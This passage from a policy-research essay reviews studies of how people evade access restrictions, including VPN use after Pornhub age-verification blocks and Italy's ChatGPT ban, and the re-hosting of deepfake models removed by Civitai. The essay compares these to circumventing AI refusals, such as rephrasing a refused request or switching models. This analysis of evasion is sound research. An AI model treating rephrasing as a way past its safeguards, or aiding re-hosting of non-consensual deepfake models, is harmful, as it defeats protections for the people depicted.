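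The states acted at different times, which complicates the comparison. Utah lost Pornhub in May 2023 and Texas in March 2024. An ordinary regression over the whole period would use Utah as part of the comparison group for Texas, although people in Utah had already changed their habits. Brown and colleagues avoided this with a stacked design. For each of 15 states they built a separate panel that runs from 16 weeks before the block to 8 weeks after it. (For Louisiana, which had no block, they used the date of the law.) Each panel holds the devices in that state, along with devices in states where Pornhub remained available throughout. They then stacked the panels and estimated a single regression:

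Yᵢₜₖ = αᵢₖ + γₜₖ + Σ β(τ) × Dᵢₖ × 1[week t is τ weeks from the block] + εᵢₜₖ

Y is the number of minutes that device i spent on a website in week t, in the panel for state k. α is the device's usual level of use, and γ accounts for anything that changed use in all the panel's states that week, such as a holiday. D is 1 for devices in the state that lost access to Pornhub and 0 for the others. β(τ) is the effect τ weeks after the block. The main results compare weeks four to eight after the block with the four weeks before it.

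The comparison group is people in other states, which avoids the double counting that comparing Pornhub with XVideos would have caused. This choice also let Brown and colleagues estimate both the own effect and the bypass effect by running the same regression for each website. The design assumes partial interference, with states as the groups, meaning that a block in Texas may change how much Texans use XVideos but not how much Californians do.

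Some people in the comparison states may also have faced age checks. Georgia Tech researchers found age-verification services on more than 500 websites in New York, which has no age-verification law. If some New Yorkers did face these checks, the estimated effects are somewhat too small. The estimate for Pornhub should be less affected, because the site blocked visitors state by state.

### Where each 100 hours went

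Before the blocks, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most-used adult sites. Brown and colleagues labelled each site compliant if it had restricted access in any way, and noncompliant otherwise. They then divided the 4.68 minutes by what happened to that time after the blocks.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours |
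|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance: it was already on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | about 50 |
| Circumvention: it stayed on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | about 30 |
| Substitution: it moved to sites without restrictions | 0.49 | about 10 |
| Cessation: it was no longer spent on adult sites | 0.49 | about 10 |

Total use fell by about 10%. Half of all use was on sites that ignored the laws, so even if the restrictions had blocked all use of the other sites and nobody had switched, the total would have fallen by only 50%. Of every 100 hours of use, the restrictions covered 50. People kept 30 of those hours by circumventing the restrictions and moved 10 to other sites, so about 80% of the restricted use continued.

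The displacement rate, as defined earlier, was 50%. Time on restricted sites fell by 0.98 minutes, from 2.39 to 1.41, while time on unrestricted sites rose by 0.49 minutes, half the amount lost. The survival figure is higher because it also includes time that stayed on the restricted sites, which made up most of the surviving time. VPN users kept visiting Pornhub, much as a chatbot user may rephrase a refused request until the same model answers it. Counting only movement between providers would miss this continued use, which accounted for three times as many hours as the use that moved.

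The 50% is higher than the roughly 24% to 32% found for soda in Philadelphia, as expected, since switching websites doesn't require driving. It is still lower than the ease of switching might suggest, possibly because the most determined users had already found a VPN, and many of those who left the restricted sites cared less. If so, we could not assume that blocking VPN access would send half of the remaining 30 hours to XVideos and end the other half. A new Utah law targets companies that let people get around the age checks, but KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit* reported that a federal judge had put part of it on hold. Utah has since begun enforcing its age checks without the VPN provisions, according to TechRadar's *Utah starts enforcing adult site age checks*, so it has not yet tested the effect of restricting VPN access.

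### How firm the VPN figure is

The Comscore data don't directly show whether a panelist was using a VPN. Comscore confirmed that its software records browsing through one, and Brown and colleagues inferred circumvention from the time people still spent on restricted sites. The inference is fairly strong for Pornhub, where use fell 54%, from 1.40 minutes to 0.64, and most of the remaining use is hard to explain without VPNs. A few visitors would have seen only the page announcing the block, and Comscore's market areas sometimes cross state lines. But the results barely changed when Brown and colleagues kept only the areas with more than 80% of their population in one state.

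It is less clear how much of the remaining use of the other restricted sites was circumvention. If 0.64 of the 1.41 remaining minutes were on Pornhub, the other 0.77 were on smaller compliant sites, which had started with 0.99 and so lost less than a quarter of their use. Some of these sites let visitors prove their age and continue, and Brown and colleagues count that legal use as circumvention. They think the amount is negligible because Pornhub accounts for most of the time on compliant sites, but its share was only 59% on their own figures, so legal use of the other sites may not be negligible.

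The labels may also be wrong for part of the period. The researchers looked for news reports of each site's response and then checked in May 2026 whether its content was accessible in states with laws. The browsing data end in December 2024, so a site that introduced age checks in 2025 could count as restricted during months when anyone could use it. Both problems would make the 30 hours an overestimate of VPN use. The estimated fall in total use doesn't depend on the labels, so the 10 hours of cessation would not change.

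Eight weeks is also a short time to form new habits. Brown and colleagues describe the effects as stable for several weeks, but the fall in time spent across all adult sites grew from 0.21 minutes in the first month to 0.50 minutes, or 8% of previous use, in the second. Part of the increase arises because the first month includes the week the block began. The second-month estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 minutes, so the data are compatible with a total fall of 5% to 11%.

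Some of the time that disappeared from adult sites may have moved to pornography on social media. Brown and colleagues found small increases in time on TikTok and Reddit but not on Twitter. The estimates are imprecise and add up to less than half of the time that disappeared. It is therefore safer to describe the last 10 hours as time no longer spent on adult sites than as time no longer spent watching pornography.

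### What search data add

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same laws using Google Trends, which reports how often people search for a term. Three months after the laws took effect, searches were 51% lower than expected for Pornhub, 48.1% higher for XVideos and 23.6% higher for VPNs.

"Expected" here comes from a synthetic control. For a single state, the method finds a weighted average of states without a law that closely matches the state's earlier searches, then uses that average to predict its later searches had it not passed a law. For example, if 30% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma and smaller shares of other states best match Louisiana's past searches, the prediction for Louisiana is the later searches in those states, weighted the same way. Lang and colleagues used an extension that handles many states adopting laws at different times,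 and they registered their hypotheses and main specification in advance.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), the preprint of the study, also re-estimates the effects under other reasonable choices, such as different start dates and comparison methods. The fall in searches for Pornhub and the rise for XVideos each appeared in at least 98% of 800 estimates. All the exceptions dated the change to when a legislature passed the law. An outside replication in mlsynth's *Generalized synthetic control*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, came within 0.15 points of three of the four published estimates on Google's 100-point scale, and within 0.70 of the fourth.

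The 48.1% rise in searches for XVideos offset only about a third of the 51% fall in searches for Pornhub, because people searched for Pornhub about three times as often before the laws. The percentages don't show this difference because Google scales each search term to its own peak. A score of 50 means half of that term's busiest week, and Pornhub's busiest week had far more searches than XVideos's. For every 300 searches for Pornhub before the laws, there were about 100 for XVideos, so the fall removes 153 searches and the rise adds 48. Lang and colleagues likewise put the net reduction at about two-thirds of Pornhub's fall. mlsynth's summary, that the laws redirected traffic without reducing it, goes further than the study does.

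The closest comparison in the Comscore data uses the same two sites. XVideos gained 0.32 minutes and Pornhub lost 0.76, so the gain was 42% of the loss, rather than a third. Neither figure is a full displacement rate, because both leave out XNXX and every smaller competitor. Counting searches also differs from counting minutes, because people with a bookmark don't search, and people who have read about a block may search for Pornhub without intending to visit it.

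VPN users whose searches are recorded in the wrong place should make the fall in Pornhub searches larger than the true fall in use, yet the 51% fall in searches is slightly smaller than the 54% fall in Comscore's records. Searches prompted by curiosity about the block may have offset the error, or the panel may differ from the public. Traffic figures fit the expected pattern better. Lang and colleagues note that sites that complied have cited drops of 80% or more. If a site locates visitors by IP address, its measured Texas traffic falls when a Texan switches to a VPN, even if that person still visits the site.

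Searches for VPNs indicate interest in getting around access restrictions, but they don't measure how many people did so. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that these searches rose 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks. People who have installed a VPN no longer need to search for one, so searches could fall while use continues.

### Hours, people and the users the laws were for

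The Comscore estimates weight people by how much they watch. Two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site. Among those that did, the heaviest third averaged 37 minutes a week and the lightest third about eight seconds. The 100 hours therefore come almost entirely from heavy users, and counting people instead of hours could give quite different results.

Fortune (2026) reported a survey by the website All About Cookies in which more than half of people asked to verify their age said they had found a way around it. Switching to a less regulated site (45%) was about twice as common as using a VPN (22%), whereas in the Comscore data, circumvention kept three times as many hours on the restricted sites as substitution moved elsewhere. Both could be true if many casual visitors switch once or twice while a smaller number of heavy users rely on VPNs. But the comparison is only suggestive,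 because the survey relies on self-reports and asked about age checks in general. Estimates of how much AI misuse moves to other models could also differ widely depending on whether they count users or harmful requests.

The panel also represents the public imperfectly. About 87% of its devices are computers, although Pornhub says that 92% of its US visits come from phones and tablets. Comscore can't see browsing in private mode, which many people presumably use to visit adult sites. Private mode doesn't hide an IP address, so it can't get around a block, and Brown and colleagues expect the missing data to affect how well the results generalise rather than to bias them. As a partial check, they looked for a rise in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that people choose for privacy, and found none. Panelists also know that a company is recording them, and people who accept this may differ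 from those who would refuse.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, because Comscore has no data on devices owned by anyone under 18. Brown and colleagues tried two indirect approaches, which gave conflicting results. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their use of adult sites less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers would get around the blocks easily. But use fell more on home computers in households with children than in households without, which suggests the opposite if children did some of that browsing. Total time on adult sites fell by 15% or less in every group they examined.

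Legislators wanted to protect children, not to reduce adults' use of Pornhub. A law could protect many children without changing adult habits, or change adult habits while protecting few children.

### The 2020 removal of unverified videos

Pornhub's removal of videos in December 2020 is closer to a refusal policy, because the site stayed open to everyone but stopped serving part of its material. Early that month, the *New York Times* reported that the site hosted videos of children and other non-consensual content. Within days, Pornhub restricted uploads to verified users and banned downloads, and Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments. It then took down millions of videos from unverified accounts, as SiliconANGLE's *Pornhub has just removed the majority of its videos* (2020) reported. Its library shrank from 13.8 million videos on 9 December to 2.9 million a week later. XVideos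 kept about 9.7 million and XNXX about 8.8 million.

Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, estimated that traffic to the dominant platform fell by 41% within a month. Over six months, visits rose by 10% at its mainstream rivals and by 55% at "fringe" sites, which are smaller and less regulated. Many fringe sites carry pirated videos or malicious software.

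The study used daily visits to 48 adult streaming sites in eight countries, with about 300 news, social media and entertainment sites as the comparison group. In slides from January 2025, Madio and colleagues set out the core of the regression:

log(visits) = … + δ₁ (after × MindGeek) + δ₂ (after × other adult sites) + δ₃ (after × MindGeek × t) + δ₄ (after × other adult sites × t)

MindGeek was the name of Pornhub's parent company. The variable "after" is 1 once the card companies had acted, and t counts weeks. δ₁ and δ₂ measure sudden changes, while δ₃ and δ₄ measure gradual ones. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient of −0.466 means visits fell to e^(−0.466), or 63%, of their expected level. Estimates of the fall for MindGeek ranged from 37% to 51%, depending on the specification.

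Most of the loss was immediate, but competitors gained only 1.3% to 1.4% a week. No single site had all the removed videos, and users had to look for substitutes. A larger share of the traffic to other sites came from search engines and aggregators, which list videos hosted elsewhere. The dominant platform responded by filing more copyright complaints to have rivals' pages removed from search results. If displacement depends on this kind of searching, a study that ends after a month or two will underestimate it.

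Using non-adult sites for comparison prevents double counting, but it assumes that visits to pornography and news sites would otherwise have followed parallel trends through a pandemic winter. The treatment also combined several changes, so some visitors may have left because their favourite videos had gone, others because they could no longer download any, and others because the newspaper report disgusted them. Madio and colleagues interpret the fall in visits as evidence of a strong preference for the removed videos. That is plausible given how much of the library disappeared, but the visit counts don't separate these motives.

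### When the larger percentage is the smaller flow

A 55% rise at fringe sites against 10% at mainstream ones sounds as if most of Pornhub's visitors went to the fringe. Whether they did depends on how large each group was to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mainstream rivals had 100 million visits a day and fringe sites had 10 million:

| | Visits before | Growth | Visits gained |
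|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream rivals | 100 million | 10% | 10 million |
| Fringe sites | 10 million | 55% | 5.5 million |

Traffic to the fringe sites grew more than five times as fast as traffic to the mainstream sites, but the fringe sites received barely a third of the new visits. To gain more visits than the mainstream sites, they would have needed starting traffic above 10/55, or about 18%, of the mainstream total. A displacement rate is a ratio of quantities, so it can't be calculated from growth rates alone.

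In their slides, Madio and colleagues also estimated the changes in daily visits. MindGeek lost 25 to 28 million visits a day within a month. Over six months, fringe sites gained 6 to 7 million a day and mainstream sites gained 27 to 43 million, so fringe sites received between an eighth and a fifth of the total gain. These estimates come from an earlier version of the work and can't be combined with the later percentages. A gain of 27 million would equal 10% growth only if mainstream rivals had started with 270 million visits a day, roughly four times MindGeek's traffic.

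The gains, at 33 to 50 million visits, also exceed the loss of 25 to 28 million. Counting every gained visit as displaced would give a displacement rate above one. The excess may reflect growth in the market over the six months, or it may arise because visits are a poor measure of use. Someone who used to spend an evening on Pornhub and now tries five small sites before finding anything makes five visits instead of one without watching more. Requests to an AI provider's rivals could rise in a similar way if refused users have to try several models.

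Brown and colleagues measured use in minutes and found that nearly all the substitution after the age-verification blocks went to XVideos and XNXX. They detected none to sites outside the top 25, though the study had enough statistical power to find a large change. Those smaller sites accounted for about 1.66 minutes a week before the blocks, so a 55% rise would have added 0.91 minutes, almost as much as the restricted sites lost in total.

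Part of the disagreement comes from comparing percentages with quantities, since even in 2020 the fringe probably received the smaller share of the traffic that moved. The studies also define the fringe differently. Madio and colleagues include any rival outside the three largest, so some of their fringe sites could be in Brown and colleagues' top 25. The 2020 shift also built up over six months, while the Comscore estimates stop after eight weeks. Finally, people who try several small sites add many visits but few minutes.

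People may also have been looking for different things in the two cases. The age-verification blocks removed a whole website, and XVideos was a close replacement. In 2020 Pornhub was still available, and those who left may have wanted particular videos that it no longer carried. If so, people who lose access to a whole site would move to the most similar large competitor, while some of those refused particular material would move to a site that specialises in it. Two cases are too few to establish this, but if it also holds for AI, a ban on a whole chatbot, such as Italy's in 2023, might be a poor guide to what happens when one model refuses a particular type of request.

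A small increase in traffic to fringe sites could still matter more than a large increase to mainstream ones, because small sites are more likely to escape regulation. Mainstream sites can attract regulation as they grow. The European Union placed XNXX under its strictest rules for online platforms in 2024, which Madio and colleagues attribute to the traffic it gained from Pornhub. But data on visits and minutes don't show whether people moved to legal videos or to videos published without the subject's consent.

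## Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban: one AI provider removed from one country

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 but remained available in the rest of the European Union. Like the Pornhub blocks, the ban removed a whole service, in this case an AI model, and economists studied its effects closely.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ban came about. In March 2023, OpenAI found a flaw that had exposed some users' chat histories and personal information to other users. Italy's data protection authority concluded that the company had violated EU privacy law and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, with a possible fine of €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. OpenAI cut off Italian IP addresses on 31 March. It restored access on 28 April, after adding age verification and a way for users to object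 to training on their data. A before-and-after comparison is more credible because few people had expected the order, which left Italians little time to prepare, and because the regulator's reasons were unrelated to how much work people were doing with ChatGPT.

Italians had few other chatbots to turn to during the ban. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Code* that Google's Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude reached Europe in May 2024. But Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) write in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* that both were still accessible during the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues also date Bard's European launch to July, so Bonabi and colleagues are probably right about Bard. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes programmers' code, kept working. Most users therefore had to do without ChatGPT, pay for a narrower tool, or reach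 ChatGPT through a VPN.

### A two-day fall in software releases

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while the ban was still in force. They used public, timestamped activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their preferred measure was whether a user published a release (a packaged version of a program that others can install) on a given day.

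The study compared the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the first Monday and Tuesday after it. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, or about half of the 2.4% average. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of roughly a tenth to one of nine-tenths. Over the next three working days, the difference was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

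The paper's headline finding, that Italian developers' output halved for two days, is therefore based on one rare type of event among the 54% of Italian users who listed an organisation. The other users showed no clear change, and neither did three broader measures of activity. Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the pattern to developers spending two days finding a way around the block and then working as before. The developers might also have postponed a few releases or learned to manage without ChatGPT.

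### Estimating the rush to VPNs

To see whether people were getting around the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at Google searches for VPNs and at the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through a series of volunteers' computers. With only one banned country, they needed a prediction of what Italy would have done without a ban. A synthetic control, as used for the age-verification laws, builds the prediction from a weighted average of untreated places. They used a variant called generalized synthetic control, which replaces the weighted average with a model:

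Yᵢₜ(0) = αᵢ + ξₜ + λᵢ × fₜ + εᵢₜ

Y(0) is the outcome in country i on day t if there is no ban. α is the country's usual level, and ξ is a change that affects every country equally that day. The term λ × f covers events that affect all countries but not equally, where f is the size of the shared movement and λ is how strongly a particular country responds to it. The model estimates f from countries without a ban, and Italy's λ mainly from Italy's behaviour before the ban. ε is what remains unexplained.

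Suppose that VPN searches rise by 5 points across Europe on the day of a big sporting event, and that in the past such events have raised searches twice as much in Italy as in other countries. The model predicts a rise of 10 points in Italy. If Italian searches actually rise by 60, the estimated effect of the ban is 50. Plain difference-in-differences would subtract the European average of 5 instead, giving an estimate of 55.

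The data covered 25 EU countries on weekdays from 13 March to 7 April. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, VPN searches in Italy were 52.2 points above the prediction. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week. These are points on Google's relative scale, not percentages of all Italian searches. Three weeks is a short time to establish how Italy usually differs from its neighbours, and the estimate would include the effect of any other Italian event that week.

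The number of people using Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.6%. Use of its "bridges", which are unlisted and harder for a firewall to recognise, rose by a statistically significant 10% or so. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges because ChatGPT was less likely to block them. They had no daily data on VPN use itself, and searches alone can't show how many people used a VPN to open ChatGPT.

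### Three estimates of the same ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper replaced the 2023 one and reached a different result. Bonabi and colleagues then disagreed with both.

| Study | GitHub users | Comparison countries | Time after the ban | Estimated effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | 2 working days | Releases down about 50% among users with an organisation |
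| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | No clear change overall; less experienced users up roughly 10% |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 4 weeks | Down 6.4% overall; novices down 15.2% |

The 2024 paper measures whether a user did anything productive on a given day, and counts releases as one of several such activities. Users in Italy closed fewer issues (entries that track bugs and requests), but their overall output did not clearly change. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, produced more. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. The project's Monash University web page, *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, reports these later findings but not the 50% fall.

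Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, whom they defined as the quarter of users with the newest accounts. They measured output by counting new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code. They argue that four days are too few to capture how software development works. But when they restricted their own data to the first week, which includes the same four days, output fell by 8.7%, so the length of the study can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

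Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise among less experienced users when they counted actions instead of active days, so the choice of measure doesn't settle the question either. When they removed the time trends from their regression, they found a statistically significant rise of about 5% in overall output. Reasonable choices about the sample, the comparison countries and the regression seem to affect even whether researchers find a rise or a fall in output.

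Two results weaken the case for a quick recovery through VPNs. The 2024 paper finds no overall fall to recover from, and the weekly estimates in *Beyond Code* (−7.9%, −2.9%, −0.7% and −7.4%) do not show a steady return to normal. The estimates for VPN searches and Tor stayed the same in the 2024 paper, but Kreitmeir and Raschky now call them "tentative" evidence of adaptation.

Evidence from outside programming suggests that many people did not get around the ban. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, applied AI-text detection to financial analysts' work. Analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban and issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy, Germany and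 France, and estimated that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews written on desktop devices. Neither study should have found an effect if everyone had used a VPN.

Bertomeu and colleagues had earlier suggested that evasion might vary because some companies don't allow VPNs on their networks and some employees wouldn't bother to set one up, while many open-source programmers work for themselves. That would fit the 2023 finding that releases fell only among users who listed an organisation, although those users' releases recovered within days.

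### How evasion shrinks a measured effect

An appendix to *Beyond Code* sets out what happens to an estimate when some people evade the treatment. Let n be the number of developers in Italy and n_c the number who still reach ChatGPT through a VPN. Only n − n_c developers really lose access, but difference-in-differences averages over all n, because the researcher can't tell who is who. If losing access changes a developer's output by τ on average, and evaders are unaffected, then:

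measured effect = [ (n − n_c) × τ + n_c × 0 ] / n = (1 − c) × τ

where c = n_c / n is the share who evade.

Suppose 100 developers each submit 10 code changes a week, and losing ChatGPT cuts that to 8, a fall of 20%. If nobody evades the ban, the measured fall is also 20%, so the estimate is correct. If 40 developers keep using ChatGPT through a VPN, the average is (60 × 8 + 40 × 10) / 100 = 8.8, and the measured fall is 12%. With 90 evaders it is 2%, and if everyone evades the ban it is zero, no matter how useful ChatGPT is.

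Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by looking only at the first week, because they expected that fewer people would have had time to adopt a VPN. They found the 8.7% fall in that week, compared with 6.4% over the four weeks. If nobody evaded the ban in the first week, and evasion explained the whole difference, about 26% of developers would have been evading it on average over the four weeks (1 − 6.4/8.7). The data are too imprecise to support that figure, since the two confidence intervals run from about 3% to 14% and from 2% to 10%. It is also doubtful that evasion started slowly, because VPN searches peaked on the first working day.

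If c were known, a researcher could divide the measured effect by 1 − c, but this would recover only the effect on people who did not evade the ban. The people with the most to lose are probably the most likely to find a VPN. Suppose that 40 of the same 100 developers rely heavily on ChatGPT and would each lose 5 changes a week without it, while the other 60 would each lose 1. If everyone obeyed the ban, the average loss would be 2.6. If all 40 heavy users evaded it, the measured loss would be 0.6, and dividing that by 1 − c, which is also 0.6, would give 1. That is correct for the light users but well under half the average for everyone. The formula also assumes that evasion takes no time, whereas the 2023 explanation for the fall in releases was that it did.

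This shrinkage is an error only for some questions. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their results as a lower bound, and Bonabi and colleagues describe theirs as an underestimate, because both want to know what ChatGPT does for programmers. The smaller number is the right one for judging what the ban achieved, since evasion is part of how people responded. The same applies to a safeguard. If a filter would prevent 20% of scam scripts without evasion but only 12% with it, its net effect is 12%. A small net effect doesn't show that the people who were actually stopped lost little.

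### From a blocked country to a refused request

The Italian ban ended too soon to show whether evasion lasts. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) studied countries such as China and Russia, where OpenAI does not allow access. Early users there needed a foreign phone number and a foreign IP address. Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT polish thousands of scientific abstracts written before its release, trained a classifier to tell the polished abstracts from the originals, and applied it to new preprints. They estimated that by August 2023 authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access.

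Scientists who don't work in English have more reason to want help with their writing, which could explain the difference. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher in those with restrictions. They conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. The evidence shows that use was far from negligible, but not how much higher it would have been with open access. Over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the comparison depends heavily on demand there.

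None of these studies yields a displacement rate, because none counted how much Italians used ChatGPT or any other model. Bonabi and colleagues came closest by testing whether programmers moved to Copilot. If programmers had switched, the ban should have reduced output less in projects whose languages Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in the others. Bonabi and colleagues considered these figures similar and took them as evidence against switching. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is in the direction switching would produce, and the test is too imprecise to rule out a moderate shift.

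Italians got around the ban mainly with VPNs, which gave them access to the same model, but a VPN doesn't help someone whose request the model declines everywhere. That person has to rephrase the request or find another model, and how quickly Italians found VPNs is little evidence of how long either would take. Most of the Italians were also doing ordinary work that they had no reason to hide, and could follow guides that people had posted openly. Someone seeking help with a crime may be more determined, or more afraid of being caught.

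There are many more rival models now than in 2023, so after a similar ban today, many people might switch to another provider instead of returning to ChatGPT. The Italian studies would then be a poor guide even to the effects of banning a whole chatbot.

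## Deepfake models: removal from one host and reappearance on others

Many image models are files that anyone can download, whereas users in Italy had no copy of ChatGPT's model to fall back on when they lost access to it. If a website deletes an image model, anyone who saved the file can upload it to another site, and users can look for it there. This happened in 2025, when Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models, removed all models made to depict real people.

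Most of these models are small add-on files for a general open-weight image model released by a company. Someone trains each one on pictures of one person, and together with the general model it generates new pictures of that person. Many people use them to make sexual images without the person's consent (sexual deepfakes).

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity. People had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Almost 2,400 new models appeared in December 2024 alone. Of about 2,000 models the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

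Those 14.9 million downloads limit what any ban can achieve. A model that someone saved in 2024 keeps working after the host deletes its copy, and no company can see how often it runs. A ban could end new downloads within a week while the number of abusive images fell slowly or not at all.

### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In August 2024, Civitai banned users from offering payment for depictions of real people, but Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found that such requests continued. In April 2025, Civitai stopped people from earning money from content showing real people and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

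The full ban followed on 22 May. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai attributed it to new laws and pressure from payment processors. In its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), the company gave uploaders "a short period of time" to retrieve their files and said the removal had to be complete that week.

Volunteers had begun organising to save the models in early May, when Civitai indicated that payment processors were forcing it to change its rules, and they sped up after the ban was announced. By July, over 5,000 of the removed models were on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had given the reporter a list of the models Civitai deleted, of which there were at least 50,000. The list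 included each file's digital fingerprint, a code computed from its contents, which helped the reporter trace copies that volunteers had uploaded under uninformative names.

A copied model found on another host is more direct evidence of movement than the Philadelphia soda sales data, because it can be recognised as the same file. Researchers couldn't tell from the sales data whether people buying soda in the suburbs used to shop in the city, so they had to infer the movement from totals.

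The 5,000 copies were about a tenth of the 50,000 deleted models, but that isn't a displacement rate, because both numbers are minimums and count files instead of use. In the data that Hawkins and colleagues collected, the 100 most popular celebrity models were only 0.3% of the total but had nearly 10% of the downloads. The copies could meet much more than a tenth of the demand if volunteers saved the popular models first, or much less if few people could find them. Download counts for the copies would help settle this, but no one appears to have published them.

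Relatively few people can move a large number of models to a new host. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied harmful image models of all kinds, including many that don't depict real people. It found 942 collections on Hugging Face that held copies for a single archive, and only 424 accounts had uploaded them. The friction argument assumes that each user has to spend time or money to get past a safeguard, but here one volunteer can re-upload models for thousands of others. A ban might discourage 99% of users from searching and still fail if the remaining 1% put the models back where everyone else can find them.

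### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the copies. It later told Transformer, for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and it asked people to report any they knew of. It did not say whether it was itself searching for the models.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that Hugging Face was slow to remove the models, that some stayed up for nearly five months, and that others remained accessible even after removals. The five-month figure is doubtful, because the report they cite for it came out less than two months after the ban. But a year after the ban, Wang and colleagues could still link the archive's listings to 3,820 files on Hugging Face. Most of the harmful models in their study did not depict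 real people, so that figure isn't a count of surviving deepfake models. It still suggests that removing reported models had not stopped Hugging Face from serving as storage for the archive.

Before the ban, Hugging Face had far fewer deepfake models than Civitai, and its written rules were stricter. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 there in December 2024, compared with about 1,900 on Civitai. Their search covered two popular model families and left out rarely downloaded models. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, and Hawkins and colleagues thought that all the models of real people probably broke this rule, but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade them. Civitai had banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages, but not the models that could make them.

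The models therefore moved from a host that had begun to enforce a ban to one that may already have had a similar rule but wasn't enforcing it consistently. A study that grouped hosts by their written policies could have misclassified Hugging Face.

### Models that outlast their removal

Two studies from 2026 measured what share of the models on an archive had already disappeared from their original host. Their results, 63.0% and 11.99%, are not directly comparable because they describe different collections.

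In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed a board on the anonymous forum 4chan for 41 days in early 2026. Users there post photographs of people, often people they know, and ask others to make sexual images of them. The researchers collected links to 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexual, and about 60% of these depicted a particular person. Nearly all the links led to one archive. Of the models shared through it, 63.0% had disappeared from the original host at least once but were still available.

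Wang and colleagues searched eight model-sharing sites by keyword. One of the sites was an archive, where they found 8,318 harmful models. Of these, 997 (11.99%) were no longer on Civitai because of a ban. Only 935 of the 23,947 models in the study depicted real people. Most of the others were for sexual images in general or for copyrighted characters, and Civitai's May ban did not cover them, so a lower share of removed models is unsurprising.

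Both studies measured the share of still-available models that a host had removed, so neither percentage is the chance that a removed model survives. A model that vanished completely could not appear in either study. The 63.0% in the forum study represents about 900 models, and it would be the same whether hosts had removed 1,000 models in total or 50,000. With 1,000 removals, 900 survivors would mean that removal almost always failed, while with 50,000, less than 2% of removed models would have survived.

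Counts of surviving models also miss people who switch to another method. Cui and colleagues found that three-quarters of the requests on the forum were for images of non-celebrities. Makers can now produce such images from a single photograph and a general model, without a model of that person. Someone who can't find a removed celebrity model could use the same method.

A few volunteers can matter a lot on the forum because most people who posted requests apparently couldn't make the images themselves. Only about 23% of requests received an identifiable response. Sixty-one regular makers who posted under a name produced about a fifth of all the sexual deepfakes the researchers found. A ban that stopped these 61 people could reduce the supply considerably, but they are also the most likely to have saved the models or to know where to find copies.

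### Forum activity after a law and a shutdown

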